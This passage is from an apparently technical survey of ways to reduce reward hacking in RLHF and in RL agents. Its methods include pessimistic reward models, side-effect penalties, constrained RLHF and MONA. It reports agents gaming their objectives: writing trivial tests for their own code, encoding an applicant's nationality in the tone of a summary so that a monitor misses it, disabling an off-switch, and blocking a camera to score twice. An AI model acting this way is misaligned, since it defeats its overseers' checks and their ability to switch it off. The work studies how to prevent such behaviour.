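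Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid the cost of an ensemble by testing how fragile one reward model's judgements are. During training, the policy generates a group of answers to each question. Answers that score above the group's average become more likely, and the rest become less likely. For each answer, the researchers calculate how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to move that answer to the other side of the average. This distance is

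$$\Delta=\frac{|\text{score}-\text{group average}|}{\|\text{features}-\text{average features}\|},$$

where the features are the reward model's internal description of the answer. The method then multiplies the answer's influence on training by $1-\epsilon/\Delta$.

Suppose two answers both score 0.5 above the average, but one is at a distance of 1 from the average features and the other is at a distance of 10. Their values of $\Delta$ are 0.5 and 0.05. With $\epsilon=0.04$, the first keeps 92% of its influence and the second only 20%. In tests on summarisation and instruction-following, with a stronger reward model as the judge, the method had a higher win rate in most settings than the alternatives, including an ensemble with the variance rule. The method accounts only for changes to the last layer. It would miss an error in the features, or an error that the reward model makes with great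 confidence.

### Training policies on separate data

Chi-squared preference optimisation assumes that the compared answers came from the base policy, but often they didn't. The answers in the public dataset UltraFeedback, for instance, come from many models, including GPT-4, and outside developers can't see GPT-4's probabilities. Barla and colleagues designed *pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation* (PEPO) for such data.

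PEPO splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains one policy on each with a variant of DPO. It then gives each answer the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns to it and rescales the results. Leaving out a small extra penalty that the theory requires, three policies might combine like this:

| Answer | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Lowest | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
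| Correct deadline | 60% | 70% | 50% | 50% | 70.4% |
| No deadline | 35% | 29% | 20% | 20% | 28.2% |
| Invented deadline | 5% | 1% | 30% | 1% | 1.4% |

Averaging the three policies would have produced invented deadlines 12% of the time. To draw an answer from the combined policy, the developer draws one from any member and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any member gives that answer, divided by the probability the chosen member gives it. In this example, 71% of draws are accepted. Drawing an answer takes longer the more the members disagree, and Barla and colleagues suggest that the system could say "I do not know" after too many rejections. The rule resembles the pessimistic imitator described earlier, which asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

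Training each member of an ensemble on separate data makes the members' sampling errors independent. If each member were equally likely to overrate or underrate an answer, all members of a ten-member ensemble would overrate it less than one time in a thousand. Errors in the evaluators' judgement would remain, because they affect every part of the data.

Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO's regret, which includes the KL penalty, depends only on the comparison policy's coverage, even if the developer doesn't know where the answers came from. The proof covers only finite lists of questions and answers, with a separate value for every pair, and the required sample size depends on the square of the number of possible answers. That makes the theorem useless for judging how many comparisons a language model needs. It also requires 27 policies for one question with 100 possible answers and a 5%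 chance of failure, whereas the experiments used two to four.

The practical results are better than the theory would lead one to expect. The researchers trained models on UltraFeedback and compared their answers with the initial model's:

| Model | PEPO | Chi-squared preference optimisation | DPO | DPO with supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 72.4% |

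These are the best win rates for each method. Barla and colleagues expect a smaller advantage when the answers do come from the base policy, as the chi-squared method assumes. PEPO also takes more computation because it runs every member of the ensemble. The large experiments used a faster version that combines the members one token at a time. In a separate test after one pass through the data, this version had a win rate of 67.8%, compared with 72.7% for the exact method.

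### Caution when choosing among many answers

Pessimism can also improve best-of-n sampling, without any change to the policy. Yu and colleagues train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the base policy. It does this well for familiar kinds of answer and badly for strange ones, so its prediction error serves as a measure of uncertainty. The score for choosing an answer is then

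$$\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\|\text{predicted features}-\text{actual features}\|^2.$$

The network trains only on answers to school maths problems and needs no human labels. Scoring an answer takes about as much extra computing as running the reward model. The table gives the highest accuracy reached with any number of draws up to 512, then the accuracy with 512 draws.

| Task | Reward model alone | Reward model and caution | Caution alone |
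|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| Harder maths | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| Varied reasoning tasks | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

Caution reduced the decline in every case. But on the two harder sets of tasks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most ordinary-looking answer worked best. A developer without correct answers to test against couldn't have known this, because neither the scores nor the prediction errors show whether the reward model is helping.

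Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and lacked the required marker before the final number. The cautious estimate ranked it 996th. The method would be less useful against a wrong answer that looked ordinary.

The prediction network has to reproduce the features of ordinary answers without also reproducing those of strange ones. More elaborate networks were more accurate but led to worse choices, because they reproduced both. Yu and colleagues' proof that caution improves on best-of-n covers only a simplified setting with linear rewards and strong assumptions.

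### Treating the proxy as evidence

Designers sometimes write a reward by hand, so there are no comparisons from which to form a set of plausible rewards. *Inverse reward design* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) forms one from the situation that the designers had in mind. The method assumes that they chose a proxy that would lead to good behaviour in that situation, and treats it as evidence about the true reward rather than as a definition of it. If $\tilde M$ is the situation they considered, the probability of a possible true reward $r$ is

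$$P(r\mid\hat r,\tilde M)\ \propto\ P(r)\,P(\hat r\mid r,\tilde M),\qquad P(\hat r\mid r,\tilde M)\ \propto\ e^{\beta J_r(\hat r,\tilde M)},$$

where $J_r(\hat r,\tilde M)$ is the reward under $r$ of a system that optimises $\hat r$ in $\tilde M$, and $\beta$ now measures how carefully the designers choose.

Suppose a designer writes a reward for a delivery robot after considering a field with a shortcut across some grass. The shortcut saves 1 unit of time. The designer can leave grass out of the reward, in which case the robot crosses it, or add a penalty large enough to make the robot go round. If crossing does 3 units of damage, going round is worth 0 and crossing is worth −2. With $\beta=1$, the designer adds the penalty with probability 88%. If grass doesn't matter, the designer adds it with probability 27%. Someone who initially thought both cases equally likely, and then saw the penalty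 in the reward, should assign a 77% probability to crossing being harmful.

Later the robot meets lava, which wasn't in the field. The designer would have written the same reward whatever lava does, so the reward contains no evidence about it. The robot may consider lava equally likely to be harmless or destructive. A robot that plans for the worst plausible reward will go round the lava, whereas one that takes the proxy literally will drive through it because nothing in the proxy discourages this.

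The calculation requires predicting how the system would behave under every proxy the designers might have written, which is hard except in small problems. It also requires a list of candidate rewards that includes the true one. If the robot's description of the world can't distinguish lava from soil, no candidate can penalise lava separately. A robot that avoids everything the designers failed to consider will also avoid harmless or useful things.

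### When caution goes too far

The same difficulty arises with learned rewards, especially when developers combine several kinds of caution. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* that a pessimistic reward model makes the KL penalty unnecessary, and that keeping the penalty rules out good policies far from the base policy. They repeatedly draw several answers, pick the one the reward model scores highest, and train the model to lower that score relative to a reference answer's while still fitting the comparisons. On a summarisation task, best-of-n sampling with the resulting model raised the win rate against human summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. Policies trained on it without a KL penalty moved far from the data and generally matched or beat DPO and the adversarial and chi-squared methods.

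There is also a more basic problem with maximising the worst case. Suppose that two reward functions explain the comparisons equally well, and the college chatbot can either give general advice or recommend a particular college:

| Answer | Value under reward 1 | Value under reward 2 | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General advice | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Particular college | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

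A developer who maximises the lowest value will choose general advice, giving up a possible gain of 0.8 to avoid a possible loss of 0.1. As with the worst-off group earlier, this choice depends on constants that comparisons do not determine. If both values under reward 2 were higher by 1, the developer would choose the particular college instead.

Subtracting a baseline's value removes this dependence, as in the adversarial method, but the result then depends on which baseline the developer chooses. If the baseline gives general advice, recommending a college could be worse by 0.1, so the developer keeps the general advice. If the baseline recommends the college, switching to general advice could lose 0.8, so the developer keeps the recommendation. A developer who is pessimistic relative to a baseline leaves it only for a policy that is better under every plausible reward.

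The developer could instead minimise the largest regret, meaning the most that the chosen answer could fall short of the best available one. Regret is a difference in value, so the unknown constants cancel without a baseline, and the particular college wins with a largest regret of 0.1. A method from 2026, *Wasserstein robust regret optimisation*, replaces worst-case value with worst-case regret in this way. (The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are.)

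But minimising worst-case regret can remove the protection that pessimism was meant to provide. With the radii used earlier, the correct deadline is worth between 0.9 and 1.1, and the invented one between 0 and 5. If the chatbot gives the correct deadline, its regret could be as high as 4.1, because the invented one might be worth 5. If it invents a deadline, its regret can't exceed 1.1. A developer using this method who had to pick one answer would therefore pick the invented deadline. The method is sensible only with a credible upper limit on the reward. If the developer knows that no answer is worth more than 1, the largest regret is 0.1 for the correct deadline and 1 for the invented one, so the developer would pick the correct deadline.

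## Constraining side effects, separate goals and planning horizon

An incomplete proxy usually does damage because raising it uses up things that it doesn't count. The most direct remedy is to stop the system from changing those things. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works with a suitable proxy. Let $s_J$ be the attributes that the proxy counts and $s_K^{(0)}$ the starting values of the ones it omits. The suitable proxy is people's own utility, with the omitted attributes set to those starting values:

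$$\tilde U(s_J)=U(s_J,\,s_K^{(0)}).$$

As long as the omitted attributes keep their initial values, this proxy equals the true utility, so any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true utility.

In the earlier recommendation example, freezing diversity and well-being at 6.5 each would let the service use only its spare attention. Utility would rise from 15 to 18.57, short of the possible 20. A service that started at that point, with revenue and engagement at 2.78 each, would have no spare attention, so freezing would allow no gain. The proxy must also weigh the counted attributes correctly. If it gave revenue twice the weight of engagement, the service would move from the same starting point to revenue of 3.52 and engagement of 1.76, and utility would fall to 18.28.

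Setting a floor for an attribute gives up less utility than freezing it. If diversity and well-being could fall to 4 but no further, maximising the proxy would end at a utility of 19.66. But a developer who can set floors for these attributes already knows that they matter. Protecting attributes that nobody has listed is harder, and the practical substitutes try to do this by penalising changes to the world in general.

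### Keeping situations within reach

A robot told to cross a room quickly may break a vase that stands in its way. The designer may never have thought about vases, but the robot can still detect that something has been lost, because no later action will bring back a situation with an intact vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, turn this idea into a penalty. Let $R(x;s)$ measure how easily the agent can get from situation $x$ to situation $s$. It is 1 if the agent is already there, lower if the journey takes many steps, and 0 if the agent can never get there. The penalty compares the current situation $x$ with a baseline situation $b$ and averages the loss over all $N$ situations:

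$$d=\frac1N\sum_{s}\max\{0,\ R(b;s)-R(x;s)\}.$$

The agent then maximises its ordinary reward minus $\beta d$, where $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

A simpler penalty would depend only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, but it would be just as large for one broken vase as for a hundred. Relative reachability does grow with the damage, though not in proportion. Suppose every combination of intact and broken vases counts equally and travel time doesn't matter. Breaking one vase then puts half of all situations out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, while breaking a hundred can't raise the penalty above 1. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the situations that people value, but learning those weights would require human feedback again.

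The choice of baseline decides which changes the agent has to answer for. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in small grid games, with these results for the version that takes travel time into account:

| Baseline | Sushi on a conveyor belt | Vase on a conveyor belt | Box in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting situation | Takes the sushi away from a customer | Rescues the vase | Moves the box safely |
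| The agent never acted | Leaves the sushi alone | Rescues the vase, then puts it back to break | Moves the box safely |
| The agent skipped only its latest action | Leaves the sushi alone | Rescues the vase | Moves the box safely |

In the sushi game, a customer will eat the dish when it reaches the end of the belt. This can't be undone, so an agent that must preserve the starting situation removes the dish. In the vase game, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. These harms came mainly from penalties with the wrong baseline, since an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi game and 0.98 in the vase game, on a scale from 0 for the undesired behaviour to 1 for the desired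 one.

Comparing each action with doing nothing for one step avoids both failures, because the agent is penalized for each change only once. However, doing nothing can itself be unsafe, as in Krakovna and colleagues' example of a car on a winding road, where it leads to a crash. Since the crash would spill any coffee in the car, the agent isn't penalized for spilling it. They also chose $\beta$ using the hidden true score. The exact calculation compares every pair of situations, which isn't feasible outside small grids.

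Even a perfectly calculated penalty would cover only lost options. If the recommendation service could restore diversity at any time, it could reduce diversity to zero without making any situation permanently unreachable. A penalty that ignored how long it takes to reach a situation would then be zero, although users would be worse off while diversity stayed low.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

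Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure lost opportunities by goals instead of situations. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, needs a set of auxiliary reward functions, which don't have to include the true one. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most that the agent could still collect under auxiliary reward $i$ after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $\varnothing$ mean doing nothing for one step. The agent maximises

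$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose three auxiliary goals are worth 10, 20 and 30 if the agent does nothing, and 10, 14 and 33 if it acts. The absolute changes add up to 9 and the values under inaction add up to 60, so the penalty for acting is $9\lambda/60 = 0.15\lambda$.

The method relies on different goals having requirements in common. Spilling paint in a factory interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor, probably including some that the designers forgot. In the experiments, the auxiliary rewards were random numbers, and five of these rewards were enough to prevent side effects in one of the grid games. The full method achieved the best outcome in all five grid games in which Turner and colleagues tested it, while an ordinary learner failed three. Relative reachability, with a baseline in which the agent never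 acts, failed two. It didn't stop the agent from disabling its off-switch in one game, and it led the agent to put a rescued vase back on the belt in the other. Turner and colleagues attribute most of their method's advantage to its baseline and to penalising gains as well as losses, and they expect relative reachability to pass too if it used the same choices.

Some side-effect penalties count gains in an agent's ability to pursue goals as well as losses, because an agent that avoids being switched off keeps its ability to pursue almost any goal. If only losses counted, the agent could disable its off switch without penalty. But as Krakovna and colleagues point out, penalising gains also makes it harder for the agent to bring about changes that people want.

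In these games, the penalty could easily block useful actions. Reaching the goal ended the game and left the agent unable to pursue any auxiliary goal, so the fraction in the formula was 1. The reward for finishing was $1-\lambda$, so with $\lambda$ above 1 the agent never finished. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high $\lambda$ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This doesn't require knowing the true reward, but someone still has to check that the first useful behaviour is also harmless.

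Delayed effects are another difficulty. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, and the agent can disable its off-switch either now or one step later. With the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, disabling the switch now differs by only 1 unit from pausing first, but by 250 units from being switched off. A version of the method that compared single steps therefore disabled the switch. The version that passed all five tests planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the game.

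### Setting the penalty while the system runs

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to agents based on language models. They replace the $Q$-values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller models or simple safety checks. The penalty $\Delta$ is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and for a cautious default, such as referring the decision to a person. The agent picks the action with the highest value of its own score minus $\lambda_t\Delta$. After each action, the system observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weight:

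$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the loss rate that the developer will accept and $\eta$ is a step size. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\eta=0.1$, a violation with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.095 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.005. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one violation, so the weight is stable when one action in 20 is a violation.

Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run loss rate is at most $\alpha$, even if an adversary chooses the situations, as long as a high enough weight eventually makes the agent safe. This condition has to exclude cases where every overseer scores a harmful action exactly like the default, because no weight would block that action. In tests on software repairs and text-based games, violation rates came close to their targets. But the system can only adjust to losses that someone detects, and only after they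 have happened. A target rate is also little help with a harm that must never occur.

### Separate scores with separate limits

Often developers do know several things that matter and have a reward model for each. The usual practice is to add the scores with fixed weights. In *constrained RLHF*, training instead maximises one score while keeping the others within limits. Let $\hat J_0(\pi)$ be the policy's average helpfulness score, $\hat C_k(\pi)$ its average score for harm of type $k$, and $d_k$ the limit on that harm. The *Lagrangian* turns the limits into adjustable penalties:

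$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \ \hat J_0(\pi)-\sum_k\lambda_k\left(\hat C_k(\pi)-d_k\right).$$

Training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the multipliers $\lambda_k$. Each multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the corresponding limit and falls when the policy respects it. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that lowering the multiplier lets training concentrate on the main reward and the other limits.

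Suppose a chatbot's helpfulness score is $2\sqrt x$ when a share $x$ of its answers contain risky advice, and the limit on that share is 4%. A penalty weight of 5 on risky advice gives exactly 4%. If the helpfulness scores later double to $4\sqrt x$, the same weight gives 16%, whereas a constrained method would raise the weight to 10 and keep the share at 4%. With a constrained method, the developer has to choose an acceptable level of risk, which is usually easier to discuss than an exchange rate between two scores.

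In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used constraints for a different purpose, to stop raising each score once it no longer tracked a trusted evaluation. They trained GPT-2, already an old model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched that of a human reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other automatic text-quality measures stood in for human judgement.

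When they maximised either reward alone, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They called the reward's value at the peak its *proxy point*. When they used both rewards together, the best pair of values differed from the two separate peaks because the rewards were correlated. The most successful method kept the policy as close as possible to the base policy while holding both rewards at this joint peak. The multipliers on the rewards could become negative, so training pushed a reward back down if it overshot. The method scored higher than standard RLHF with the same number of tuning runs, and its performance deteriorated less when training lasted three times as long. Setting the reward thresholds 10% above or below the joint peak gave worse results.

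Finding the thresholds took ten training runs. A search that adjusted them during a single, longer run also performed well. However, Moskovitz and colleagues caution that the range of workable thresholds was small, so the search may have started near a good answer. All versions needed some access to the trusted evaluation.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the approach with one reward model based on a large language model. With only one reward, the best constrained policy has the same form as under an ordinary KL penalty, with the penalty's weight chosen to reach a target score. It therefore has the same weakness for rare, overrated answers. In the earlier deadline example, where the reward model scored invented deadlines at 2.5, different targets have these results:

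| Target score | Invented deadlines | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 (10% below the proxy point) | 0.5% | 0.83 |
| 0.94 (the proxy point) | 2.9% | 0.86 |
| 1.03 (10% above) | 7.4% | 0.85 |

The average true reward hardly changes, but invented deadlines more than double with a 10% overshoot. The tenfold cap described earlier does better than any of these targets.

Another problem with alternating updates is that the theory Moskovitz and colleagues cite guarantees only that the average of the policies over the whole run converges. Training could swing between a policy with no risky advice and one with 8%, which average 4%, and the company would release whichever came last. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) modifies the update with the intention of making the final policy converge.

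### A constraint is also a proxy

A harm limit may only move the problem, because it applies to the harm model's score and not to harm itself. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, once the multipliers are fixed, maximising the Lagrangian is the same as maximising the single reward $R-\sum_k\lambda_kC_k$. A policy can exploit errors in that reward as it can in any other. If the most helpful-looking answers include harmful ones that the harm model misses, training will favour them, and the measured harm will stay within the limit while the true harm rises.

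But an incomplete constraint can still be useful. If the recommendation service had to keep diversity at 5 or above and nobody thought of well-being, maximising the proxy would still drive well-being to zero, but utility would end at 17.2, compared with 14.1 without the constraint and 15 at the start. The theorem on incomplete proxies still applies to whatever the developer has neither counted nor constrained, so this result depends on well-being having a tolerable minimum.

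A limit also puts less pressure on a reward model than a weighted sum does. With a weighted sum, the system always gains by lowering the harm score further, even when the remaining differences in score are mostly error. With a limit, that incentive disappears once the score is well below the limit. It returns if making the policy more helpful raises the harm score to near the limit, so developers should concentrate trusted evaluations there.

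### Planning no further than an overseer can judge

Some exploits need several steps, and each step may look harmless on its own. For example, an agent that writes the tests for its own program can write very easy ones and then pass them all. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this *multi-step reward hacking*: at least two steps are necessary for the high reward, and neither is sufficient alone. Their remedy is *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval* (MONA), which changes what each action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ is trained to maximise:

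$$\text{ordinary RL: } r_i+\gamma r_{i+1}+\gamma^2r_{i+2}+\dots\qquad\quad \text{MONA: } r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

The first MONA term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's approval, a prediction of how much the action will help later. The overseer must make this prediction without seeing the action's results.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary RL gives an agent an incentive to influence every later situation and reward, whereas MONA gives it an incentive to influence only the current ones. The agent therefore gains nothing from writing easy tests unless the overseer approves of them. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action, and MONA doesn't address single-step hacks. For example, in the programming task, the agent could write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

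The researchers tried the programming task with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which wrote ten tests for each problem and then the code. Another model rated the tests for correctness but not coverage. Ordinary RL earned a high measured reward by producing correct but trivial tests, and its code did poorly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA, trained with the same rewards, had a lower measured reward, but its code did better on the separate tests. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer, which they think affected learning in subtle ways.

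In another experiment, the agent rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to decide whether to approve the loan. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. Under ordinary RL, the agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, and a monitor did not detect this. The agent described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. The MONA agent scored about as high as an agent can without using nationality, and changing the nationality on the form did not affect its decisions.

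The protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made the decision, and approval for the summary depended on that decision. The agent again learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, to influence the copy. This is a reason for caution about the hindsight feedback described earlier, which deliberately shows evaluators a simulated outcome. Farquhar and colleagues expect feedback based on foresight to be safer for very capable systems, with other methods used to address single-step hacks.

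### What is lost when approval lacks foresight

The approval a MONA agent receives limits how well it can plan. If the approval for an action equals the future reward the best policy would then get, the agent finds the best policy. If it equals the future reward an expert would then get, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Both results concern the measured reward, which may differ from the true objective.

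If the approval is always within $\varepsilon$ of its ideal value, the agent can prefer a worse action to the best one only if their ideal values differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. It therefore loses at most $2\varepsilon T$ in reward over $T$ steps. With an error of 0.05, it could lose up to 2 units of reward over 20 steps, so small errors may matter in long tasks.

Farquhar and colleagues examined this trade-off in a grid game. The agent earns a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects this. If the agent blocks the camera with one box, it can score twice. With accurate approval, an agent that optimised one step at a time pushed in a single box, as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer planning horizon to finish the task, but too long a horizon led it to block the camera and score twice. An intermediate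 horizon worked even with a lot of noise. Finding that horizon in a real task would require knowing how many steps the hack takes.

The method also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that top players thought was a mistake but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who agreed with those players would not have approved it. The loss is therefore greatest where the system's foresight most exceeds the overseer's. Accepting this loss is more worthwhile when measured outcomes are unreliable, because a surprising plan may then score well only because the reward is wrong.

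Removing the incentive also doesn't guarantee that the agent won't hack. It could take the first step of a hack because that step also looks good on its own, and then exploit the result. A longer horizon doesn't reliably raise the total reward either. In one constructed example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step the largest unit that overseers can evaluate accurately. In January 2025 they considered MONA unnecessary for most systems at the time, but thought it might be needed where a developer could not tolerate even rare disguised failures and did not trust the monitor to catch them all.

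## Correcting the objective while optimisation runs

Penalties, limits and approval rules require designers to decide in advance how to restrain the system. People can also watch what the system does and change its objective when it starts to cause damage. This way, they don't have to foresee every attribute the system might sacrifice, but they have to notice the damage in time, and the change has to take effect.

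### Replacing the proxy at regular intervals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model of an incomplete proxy by having a person intervene at fixed intervals. The person looks at everything that has happened so far, then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the system off. Each proxy still counts only some of the attributes. Utility no longer has to fall without limit, because the person can switch the system off first. How much good the system can do before the person switches it off depends on how it raises the proxy.

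If the person knows nothing about how the system raises the proxy, the plan with the best worst case is to switch the system off immediately, for a gain of zero (Proposition 3). For example, a recommendation service might raise revenue by 0.01 a day while cutting diversity by 100 a day. This counts as optimisation because the proxy would rise, but people would be worse off however briefly the service ran.

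Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is *efficient*, meaning it doesn't waste resources. It may still cut diversity, but only to put the freed attention into something the proxy counts. The best proxy then depends on each attribute's sensitivity (the utility gained per unit of resources). If the person can count $J$ attributes at a time, then by Theorem 3 they should count the $J$ with the highest sensitivities and use their own utility as the proxy, with the other attributes fixed at their current values. Close enough to the current state, any efficient change that raises this proxy also raises true utility, because it moves resources from attributes where they currently add less utility to attributes where they add more. The theorem requires the counted attributes to be strictly more sensitive than all the others. It also assumes that utility and the resource limit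 are smooth, and that an attribute doesn't become more valuable, or take fewer resources to increase, as it grows.

In the recommendation example, the scarcest attributes are the most sensitive. Revenue and engagement start far below diversity and well-being, so the designers' proxy of revenue plus engagement is right until all four attributes reach 5, where utility is 20. If the designers step in only when revenue and engagement have each reached 6, diversity and well-being have each fallen to 3.74 and utility to 19.48. If they wait until revenue and engagement each reach 7, utility falls to 16. A slight delay therefore loses little utility, but the loss grows quickly as the delay lengthens.

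A late correction can still repair the damage in this model, though real communities may not recover so easily. With revenue and engagement at 6, diversity and well-being are now the more sensitive pair, so if the designers switch the proxy to them, the service will move back towards 5.

Proposition 4 extends the local improvement to repeated reviews. At each review, the person recalculates the sensitivities and issues a new proxy. Utility keeps rising as long as each review comes before the system can leave the region where Theorem 3 holds. Suppose the service raises revenue and engagement by 0.5 each per day. With daily reviews, it can pass the best point by at most 0.5, which leaves utility at 19.89 or more. With weekly reviews, revenue and engagement are each at 4.5 at the first review, so the person has no reason to change the proxy. By the second review, the service has reached the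 proxy's maximum, with diversity and well-being at zero and utility at 14.14.

### Reaching the best state two attributes at a time

The guarantee of improvement ends when the top $J+1$ sensitivities are equal, which may happen well short of the best state. Suppose revenue, engagement and diversity are each at 3 and well-being is at 8.54, giving a utility of 17.54. If the designer can include only two attributes in the proxy ($J = 2$), Theorem 3 no longer applies, because the top three sensitivities are equal.

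Proposition 5 solves this by combining changes of proxy with the frozen attributes of the previous section. At each review, the person counts only the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, and the system must hold everything else constant. Each step is a trade between two attributes, and repeating it leads to the highest possible utility. From the state above, three trades are enough:

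| Attributes traded | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Start) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8.54 | 17.54 |
| Revenue and well-being | 6.40 | 3 | 3 | 6.40 | 18.81 |
| Engagement and revenue | 5 | 5 | 3 | 6.40 | 19.40 |
| Diversity and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20.00 |

This result requires both a system that can leave unlisted attributes alone and a person who can keep revising the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that each is hard to achieve. The person must also know which attributes currently matter most, including ones that no proxy has counted yet. This is easier than listing every attribute in advance, because people often notice losses they didn't predict, but they can't correct the proxy for losses they can't see.

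### Collecting labels on the current policy's answers

Developers of language models can correct the objective during training by retraining the reward model. The policy generates new answers, people compare them, and the reward model learns from these comparisons before the policy trains again. The labels then cover more of the policy's current behaviour.

In the earlier deadline example, training with a KL penalty raised the share of answers with an invented deadline from 0.01%, which was easy to miss in the original data, to 99.88%. If evaluators can check the deadlines and the reward model learns to give invented ones no reward, repeating the training from the base policy produces the correct deadline 99% of the time.

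The choice of which answers people compare affects how many pairs set an answer with an invented deadline against one without. If both answers come from the base policy, about two of 10,000 pairs include an invented deadline. If both come from the trained policy, nearly every pair contains two invented deadlines, and only about 24 of 10,000 make that comparison. If the developer pairs each of the trained policy's answers with one from the base policy, almost all 10,000 make it.

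Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove how many labels retraining can save. They study a version of DPO that starts each round by sampling pairs of answers from the current policy. A large enough batch of labels moves the policy closer to the target, which is the best policy under a KL penalty. The new policy's answers are more informative about the target than the old ones were, so the next batch reduces the error further. Let $C$ measure how badly a policy at the starting distance from the target might cover it, and let $\varepsilon$ be the permitted error in the policy's parameters. The number of labels needed grows as

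$$C\ln\frac1\varepsilon\ \text{ with fresh answers each round},\qquad \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ with answers from the base policy only}.$$

No method that relies on the base policy's answers alone can avoid the second rate in the worst case. With $C=1{,}000$, and leaving out constants and other factors, the formulas give:

| Permitted error | Labels, base policy's answers only | Labels, fresh answers each round |
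|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 2,300 |
| 0.01 | 10 million | 4,600 |
| 0.001 | 1 billion | 6,900 |

The table shows how the numbers grow, but it isn't suitable for planning a budget. Fresh answers don't remove the factor $C$, because the first batch still comes from the base policy and must be large enough to show how to improve it. If the base policy almost never gives good answers, that batch may have to be impractically large. Kim and colleagues also propose choosing in advance a set of comparisons that covers all the relevant features, which removes the dependence on $C$ and needs only two rounds.

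The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that labels reflect people's true preferences, and that the target policy differs from the base policy only through a weighted sum of known features. Large language models don't fit that description exactly. In experiments, DPO with fresh answers did better than DPO with old ones and improved steadily from round to round. However, the paper cites earlier work in which repeated training on one AI judge's labels led to overfitting.

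Experience with whole RLHF systems is also mixed. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) examined repeated retraining on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark with simulated feedback. Later rounds tended to produce less overoptimisation but also smaller gains. Restarting from the base policy each round was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies with other starting points often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. Going back to the base policy is therefore probably the better choice for a developer who suspects that the last round went wrong.

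The new labels also have to contain new information. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) tested updating the last part of a reward model during training, using labels generated by the original reward model. This worked only slightly better than not updating it. A reward model that overrates invented deadlines will also label them as good, so someone or something else has to check the deadlines.

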